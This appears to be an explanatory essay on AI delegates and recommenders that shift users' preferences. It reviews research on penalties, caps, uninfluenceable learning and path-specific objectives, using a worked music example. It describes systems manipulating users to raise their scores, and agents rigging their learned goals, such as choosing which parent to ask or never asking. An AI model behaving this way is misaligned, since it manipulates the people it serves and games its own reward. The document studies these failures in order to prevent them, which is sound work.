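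The distance between the user and the assistant's picture of them depends only on λ and on how fast circumstances change. Users in the model decide how much to rely on the assistant by that distance, so they keep relying on it while both fall further behind those circumstances. The researchers call this a trust trap. A company that judged the assistant by how well it matched its user would see nothing wrong, as with the logs for Mira and Jonas.

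The equations can also describe a misreading. If w is zero, so that nothing outside corrects the user, V and M meet at a point between where each began:

(λ × starting V + α × starting M) / (λ + α)

When the user's preferences shift towards the assistant's choices as fast as the assistant learns those preferences, the two meet halfway. The assistant ends up matching the user perfectly, but half of the improvement comes from the user moving towards the assistant's mistake.

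To reduce lag, the researchers suggest weakening the pull and speeding up the assistant's learning whenever the user is far from E. They acknowledge that a real system can't observe E and would need some substitute for it. They also acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that circumstances in their model always change in the right direction. An assistant that held people to their earlier values might protect them if their society were drifting towards cruelty, or protect Bob if his friends were all turning to conspiracy theories.

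The model shows that anchoring makes people worse off when they have good reason to change, but it doesn't show whether they have such a reason. For music, it is hard to say what E would be, since nothing about Mira's circumstances makes folk or electronic the correct taste.

Tomašev and colleagues connect their result to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that people whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of their past, present and expected future values. On their reading, an assistant that learns only from a user's history gives the future self no weight. If we combine just Mira's starting and adapted valuations, folk comes out ahead only when the starting ones get more than two thirds of the weight. Weighting is a reasonable way to express a compromise, but the outcome would depend on the weights, and nobody has a way to measure them.

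### What to play next month

A company can use different scores for different decisions. It can use Mira's current valuations to choose what she hears tonight, but Breakey's argument implies that it should not use them to choose what new listeners hear. The natural shifts reward is better for new listeners because it gives a delegate no credit for the taste it produced in the previous group. No score is convincing on whether to steer Mira back towards folk, and Lang's suggestion of raising it with her is the most sensible. With conspiracy videos or a patient's state of mind, the caution of giving every version of the person a veto is justified, provided that the company also checks what the person would live through month by month.

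The scores that are easiest to calculate offer the least protection against influence. A company can calculate real-time, final and myopic rewards from data that its delegate already produces. The initial reward also requires a record from before the delegate started, and the natural shifts reward requires both that record and data from people who don't have a delegate. A company that never collected this information will train on the satisfaction of people whom its delegate has already changed.

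## Limiting how far a learner moves its user

Whichever score a company chooses, it can also limit how far its delegate moves people's tastes. It can build the limit into the objective, with a penalty for changing a user or a rule against it. It can also restrict what the system learns from choices it influenced. Limits in the objective matter most when a system would score better by changing people. Mira's delegate never planned to change her, so in her case restricting what it learns matters at least as much.

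### A theory of how people choose their tastes

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Micah Carroll and three colleagues tested a penalty for changing users' preferences, two years before they compared the eight objectives. They used simulated users whose preferences they could inspect at every step.

These users change by a rule from economics. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, propose that people adopt worldviews, which then shape how they judge their experiences. Someone considering a new worldview weighs how good the resulting life would seem from the new worldview against how good it seems from the present one. A trait called mindset flexibility sets the two weights. If λ is the weight on the present worldview, adopting a new taste is worth

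(1 − λ) × enjoyment by the new taste + λ × enjoyment by the present taste

If Mira chooses her own music and adopts a taste for electronic, she will play electronic. With her starting valuations and λ at 0.9, as in the simulation, and ignoring effort, that is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.3. Keeping her taste and playing folk is worth 8, so she has no reason to change unless λ is below a third.

If the delegate plays electronic music regardless of her taste, keeping that taste is worth only 6, while adopting the new one is still worth 6.3, so she does better to change at any λ below 1. On this theory, people have a reason to keep a taste because they can act on it, and a delegate that chooses for them removes that reason.

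Bernheim and colleagues also prove that, in a simple version of the theory with two possible actions, the best new worldview is always at one end of the range. Which end depends on which side of a threshold the person starts.

### Penalising the shift

In the simulation, each taste and each item of content is a direction on a circle. A user's enjoyment of an item is the cosine of the angle between the two, so a perfect match is worth 1 and an opposite item −1. At each step, the recommender offers a mix of items and the user picks one. The user's taste then tends to move towards one that would be more convenient given the feed they expect. Users expect the most common items in the current feed to become even more common. After a feed with 60% of one type and 40% of another, they expect about 77% of the first.

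All the users start near 130°. Their choices are most predictable around 80° and 270°, especially 270°. Predictable users pick well-matched items more reliably, which raises engagement. A recommender that plans ahead therefore gains by moving people to 270°. With random recommendations, users drift towards 80° instead. The researchers call this the natural shift and use it as their baseline.

Their penalty measures how much better a user likes the items now than they would have liked the same items with a reference taste:

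shift from a reference taste = Σ (enjoyment by current taste − enjoyment by reference taste)

objective = Σ enjoyment by current taste − ν₁ × shift from initial taste − ν₂ × shift from natural taste

The researchers set ν₁ and ν₂ both to a third, which gives equal weight to enjoyment as judged by the user's current, initial and natural tastes. They trained recommenders with and without the penalty, some planning one step ahead (myopic) and some over a long horizon. These are the average totals over 1,000 simulated sessions.

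| Taste used to judge | Myopic, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalty | Long horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty gave users the most enjoyment measured by their final tastes, but almost none measured by their initial tastes. It had gathered their tastes around one point on the circle. An item at 270° scores −0.77 for someone whose taste is still at 130°. The myopic recommender moved tastes in the same direction, but less far.

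With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users much closer to both reference tastes. Users' enjoyment, judged by their current tastes, fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers describe this loss of about 30% as slight, but a company that earns money from engagement would notice it.

The penalty also works in Mira's example if the three valuations count equally. Once her taste has changed, a month of electronic is worth 9 by her current valuations, 6 by her starting ones and 7 by the baseline, for a total of 22. A delegate that had played folk all along would get 8 from each, for a total of 24. Changing her taste was worthwhile after 18 months under the real-time reward, but with the penalty, planning further ahead no longer makes it so. If the starting and baseline valuations each counted for less than a third as much as her current ones, planning far enough ahead would make the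 change worthwhile again.

The penalty works less well if the company adopts it only after a year. By then, folk scores 5 + 8 + 8 = 21 for Mira, and electronic scores one point more. But a delegate that planned far enough ahead might play folk for months until her taste for it came back and its total rose to 24. A penalty meant to stop the delegate from steering Mira would then give it a reason to steer her back without asking.

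### What the simulation leaves open

A company can't train on what real people privately enjoy, so Carroll and his co-workers also tried a version that needs only recorded choices. They recorded 10,000 ten-step sessions under a mixture of recommenders, trained a second model on 7,500 of them to learn how the programmed users change, and kept the rest to check it. The second model guesses a user's taste, then predicts a choice from it using a formula the researchers supplied. Some such assumption is necessary because very different tastes could otherwise explain the same choices.

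The researchers trained new long-horizon recommenders on the learned users and tested them on the original programmed ones. The summed scores were 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it, close to the earlier result.

The learned model was worse at detecting harm. It ranked the recommenders correctly, but it estimated 7.17 where the true score was 3.36. It also estimated that the first unpenalised long-horizon recommender scored 2.05 by users' natural tastes, when the true score was −1.09. A company that relied on this audit would conclude that its users were getting things they would have liked anyway.

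The recorded sessions probably contributed to this error. In half of them, the content was a completely random mix four times in five, which made the natural shift easy to learn but provided little data on a recommender pushing everyone to one place. Many companies would have the opposite problem, with plenty of data from recommenders that push people and hardly any from random ones.

The summed score can't show that the penalty made anyone better off, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum. The result of 16.05 against 6.33 shows that the training worked. Whether users gained depends on how much weight their initial and natural tastes deserve, which the simulation can't determine.

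The users were also artificial in ways that favoured the result. The researchers chose an environment where a system would gain by changing people, and they acknowledge that not every real service is like this. Real people's tastes also depend on their beliefs about the world, not only on what they expect to see in a feed. The simulation is good evidence that a long-horizon system will exploit such an opportunity if one exists and that a penalty can stop it, but it provides little evidence of how often real delegates have one.

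### A cap on the total shift

A penalty lets a system change someone if the gain is large enough. Kanwal and Tran propose a firm limit in *Constructive Alignment*, as one of five conditions on systems that influence people. At each time t, they compare the preferences a person would be expected to have under the system with those expected under a baseline policy, and write Δ(t) for the distance between them. The system must then satisfy two conditions:

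sum of Δ(t) over the whole period ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

B is a budget for total influence, and δ is the largest gap allowed at any one time. When preferences can't be observed directly, Kanwal and Tran suggest measuring the distance between the choices they lead to in a fixed situation. The hidden-pick choices suit this measure well. In month 12, Mira chose electronic 69% of the time, and similar listeners without a delegate chose it 45% of the time, so Δ(12) is 0.24. Her taste changed in month 7, so the gap was 0.24 in each of the last six months, and the year's total is 1.44. The delegate would have exceeded a budget of 1 in month 11.

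Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap, however quickly it opened. It therefore would not distinguish Mira from a listener whose gap reached the same size by growing 0.02 every month.

| | Mira, sudden change in month 7 | Steady change all year |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in month 12 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Largest rise in one month | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Total of the monthly gaps | 1.44 | 1.56 |

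Any δ of at least 0.24 allows both changes, and the slower one uses more of the budget. To limit speed, a company would need a separate cap on the monthly rise, Δ(t) − Δ(t − 1). The budget also keeps running down after a taste has settled, so a constant gap of 0.05 would use up a budget of 1 after 20 months.

A small gap also doesn't guarantee that someone's ranking stays the same. If δ were 0.10, Mira could go from 45% to 55% electronic. By the logit rule, she would then value electronic about 1 point above folk, so her ranking would have reversed even though the company stayed within its limit.

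If companies measure the gap on averages, they can miss changes in individual listeners. Suppose a delegate moves half its listeners from 45% to 69% electronic and the other half from 45% to 21%. The average is still 45%, so the measured gap is zero even though every listener has changed. Measuring each listener separately avoids this, but as with the fixed-model test, there are too few choices for a precise estimate. Even 100 hidden-pick choices leave a margin of error of about 9 points on Mira's 69%, nearly as large as a 0.10 cap.

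### Who sets the cap, and a taste worth keeping

Kanwal and Tran leave the budget, the maximum gap and the baseline open because choosing them depends partly on values. The provider is a poor choice to make these decisions alone, since a loose cap saves it money in the version of the story where electronic music costs it £2 a month less in royalties. A regulator could reasonably set limits for diets or political reading, where a narrowed taste can damage health or affect other people, but it would have no good basis for deciding how much someone's taste in music may change. For music, the listener seems the right person to decide, and the company should have to explain what the number means.

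The baseline must be chosen as carefully as the cap. Kanwal and Tran note that the right baseline depends on the setting, and that for a teaching system it might be a human tutor. They also accept that no intervention is a bad baseline when a person's existing course involves something like addiction. The reader who asked to be weaned off celebrity gossip is a milder case. Without the delegate, he would have kept reading it, so a cap measured from that baseline would prevent the change he asked for.

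A cap would also block a taste that Mira was glad to have gained. If she heard the whole story, listened to the old mix for several months and still preferred electronic, the gap would still be 0.24. Another of Kanwal and Tran's conditions, reflective endorsement, requires that the person support what happened, judged by the preferences they have at the end. But a system has to meet both conditions, so her approval would not raise the cap. To get back under it, the delegate would have to talk her out of a taste she likes, or play her less electronic until the taste faded.

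A better rule would make her new taste the baseline only after she had kept it through an offer test, not just approved of it. Even with the test, the changes could add up over repeated resets. With a cap of 0.10 and a reset each year, a delegate could take her from 45% to 69% electronic in three years without breaking the rule. The company should therefore keep her original record and show her the total change at each reset.

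### Learners that cannot steer what they learn

Another reason to limit the evidence is that a value learner can affect the answers it gets if it acts while it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the first answer as a goal. Banking earns 10 points and medicine 1, so if the mother always says banker and the father always says doctor, a child who wants a high score will ask the mother.

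Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can shift, on average, the goal it ends up with. They call it uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the learner can discover but not alter. For example, if a learner gets its goal by asking one of two parents, and both would always give the same answer, asking either one reveals the goal without changing it.

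A learner can manipulate a process even if it cannot push that process in either direction on average. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to make its own side win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that its goal is a black win if it plays white and a white win if it plays black. Each goal is still equally likely, but the program would now be trying to make its own side lose, which is much easier. A company that checks only whether its delegate moves listeners towards one genre on average could miss similar manipulation.

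The researchers tested these processes with a simulated agent on a small grid, where it could visit either parent or collect money or a stethoscope. They compared it with an agent whose goal was whatever the mother would have said, whether or not it asked her. The scores include a small penalty for each move.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent did | Its own score | Its score by the mother's answer | Comparison agent's score |
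|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visited the mother, though it knew her answer, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Asked the father, who was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, equally likely to be either | Asked the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

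The second row is the most worrying case for AI delegates. The agent had enough information to know that asking would give it a harder goal, so it scored better by never asking. If a delegate scored itself by its own estimate of what Mira wants, and expected folk listeners to be harder to satisfy, it would also score better by never offering her folk.

Armstrong and colleagues show that designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by replacing the answer the learner gets with the one it would have got under a fixed default. They compare this to telling an agent to pursue whatever people would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that about what people would have written. For Mira, the corresponding goal is her baseline taste, which favours folk in 55 choices out of 100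 however much electronic music the delegate plays her.

The protection depends on how good the default is. In the grid experiment, the researchers stipulated that the mother's answer was correct. The larger drawback is that the designers must settle almost everything in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If Mira writes in month 9 that she has come to love electronic music, a strictly uninfluenceable delegate has to ignore her, because she might have written something else if it had played other music.

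### Removing the gain from a change of taste

A less strict approach accepts that the delegate will influence the person but doesn't reward it for doing so. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply this approach to what they call delicate state, a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Developers may be unable to list the right beliefs, but they can train the system so that changing anyone's beliefs doesn't increase its reward.

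The system's actions can raise its score by several routes. A music delegate might raise it by finding a better folk album, or by making Mira easier to please. A path-specific objective counts only the first. When the system evaluates a plan, its developers replace the taste that the plan would produce with the taste the person would have had under some default:

score of a plan = reward from the plan's effects on everything else, with taste as it would have been under the default

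The default can be a trusted policy, an estimate of how the taste normally evolves, or the current taste. Farquhar and colleagues consider the trusted policy the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the person. If the default is the current taste, which is the simplest option, a delegate planning two years ahead in January would value folk at 8 and electronic at 6 throughout, and would play folk. It would ignore the eventual rise of electronic to 9, so it would have no incentive to influence the person's taste.

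Farquhar and colleagues illustrate such a system with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points and the long path is worth 1, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The agent with a path-specific objective treats the person's position as fixed, so pushing gains it nothing, and it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

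The same flexibility lets a delegate follow a taste that changed for other reasons, which an uninfluenceable learner might ignore. It also means that a delegate that changed Mira's taste by accident would play electronic from month 7 on, just as her actual delegate did. A path-specific objective would not have helped her, because it removes the incentive to influence the user and her delegate had no such incentive.

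Farquhar and colleagues found this limitation in their own simulation, which assumes that readers become more interested in any topic they see. Three versions of the method slowed the change in readers' interests without much loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. But the interests still changed, and even a recommender that picked topics at random changed them somewhat. Accurate recommenders show people the same topics more often, which makes their interests change faster. The researchers conclude that removing the incentive is safe only where side effects are unlikely to do harm, a property they call stability. Developers can't easily prove stability, but they can disprove it with an example, and Mira would be one for music delegates.

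### Giving less weight to influenced choices

A company can address accidental change by discounting choices that people made under the delegate. Suppose it has Mira's 100 hidden-pick choices from month 1, when she chose electronic 40 times, and the 100 from month 12, when she chose it 69 times. If each later choice counts for a fraction w of an earlier one, the estimated share of electronic is

(40 + 69w) / (100 + 100w)

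With equal weights the answer is 54.5%, and the delegate plays electronic. At any w below about 0.53, it plays folk.

Ordinary listening needs a much heavier discount because there is far more of it. If the record also held 2,000 plays under the delegate, 95% of them electronic, those plays would outweigh the 100 early choices unless each counted for little more than a hundredth of an early choice. It seems better to weight each play by how much Mira did to choose it. A track that ran to the end while she cooked is almost no evidence of her preference, but a track she went out of her way to find deserves nearly full weight, because she had to act against the default. Jonas's skips corrected his delegate for the same reason.

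Discounting makes the delegate slow to notice when a listener's taste has really changed, and that listener gets worse choices as a result. Suppose Mira has learned to like electronic and would keep it through any offer test. With a weight of 0.3 on the later choices, the estimate is 46.7% and the delegate plays folk, which is now worth 5 to her instead of 9.

Companies could instead try to adjust users' choices for the recommender's influence. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* trains one model to infer a user's initial taste from later choices, and another to predict how that taste would have developed under a different recommender. The first did about as well as a calculation that used the exact rules by which the simulated users changed. The second was less accurate, partly because it relied on the first model's estimates.

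In Mira's example, a company might compare its users with people it had made wait for the delegate and find that a year of electronic music shifts preference toward electronic by an average of 5 points. Subtracting 5 from her current 4-point preference for electronic leaves folk ahead by 1, as in the baseline. But the same correction would be wrong for a listener who had always preferred electronic by 4 points, and the company cannot tell the two listeners apart from their month 12 choices. Confirmation prompts and occasional picks from outside the predicted taste would provide some cleaner evidence, though people may approve a choice or let a track play with little thought.

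### Asking people how they want to change

All these methods need someone to decide which changes count as unwanted, and the user can often do so in advance. Franklin and colleagues distinguish meta-preferences, about what one's preferences should be, from preference-change preferences, about how they form. Someone might be happy to end up liking jazz but object to a company secretly causing the change. They cite a 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act as an example of law that covers the method of influence. The draft would have banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour harmfully.

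A delegate could ask about both at sign-up and use the answers to set its limits.

| Question for Mira | What her answer would set |
|---|---|
| Is there any music you would like to learn to like? | Changes that do not count against the cap |
| If you come to prefer something because the delegate played it, should it follow you? | The weight on choices made under the delegate |
| How far may your listening change before the delegate checks with you? | The cap |
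| May it bring back music you used to hear, to see whether you miss it? | Permission for offer tests |

Concrete questions like these are probably more useful than general ones, since people's stated priorities in the PRISM data barely predicted what they rewarded. But Mira would be answering them in her first five minutes with the service, about a taste she has not yet acquired. Most people will accept whatever options the company preselects, so the defaults need as much scrutiny as the questions.

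Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If Mira had idly ticked a box saying that she wanted to stay a folk listener, it would be strange for the delegate to hold her to it in month 12, when she values electronic 4 points higher. Alice's instruction to refuse her requests for fast food is different, because she gave it to protect her health and expected to be tempted later. A delegate needs to record each limit, why the person set it, and how much they cared about it.

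Meta-preferences can adapt too, as the obedient wife's may have. The company can keep Mira's dated answers and show her the old ones when it asks again. The company should ask her itself, because a delegate that chooses when to ask can pick a moment when she is likely to agree. Armstrong and colleagues' agent did something similar when it chose which parent to visit.

For a delegate like Mira's, a cap may make the most sense as an alarm. When the gap between her choices and the baseline passes the limit she set, the company would tell her and offer the old mix of music for a few months, without blocking her new taste. An alarm would be too slow for the conspiracy videos, where the system has a reason to convert Bob and the early steps cause the damage, so there the limit has to apply before the system acts.

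| Limit | Failure it prevents | Failure it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for shifted tastes | A system that plans ahead makes people easier to please | The system steers someone back to an old taste without asking |
| Cap on divergence from a baseline | A large change builds up, whether or not anyone intended it | The delegate blocks a taste the person is glad to have gained |
| Uninfluenceable learning | A learner seeks out the answers that are easiest to satisfy | The delegate ignores a change of mind that nobody planned for |
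| Path-specific objective | A system profits from changing someone | Developers trust it while tastes keep drifting by accident |
| Less weight on influenced choices | The delegate's guess confirms itself | The delegate plays music that the person has outgrown |
| Asking in advance | The company decides alone which changes are acceptable | A hasty answer at sign-up binds the person later |
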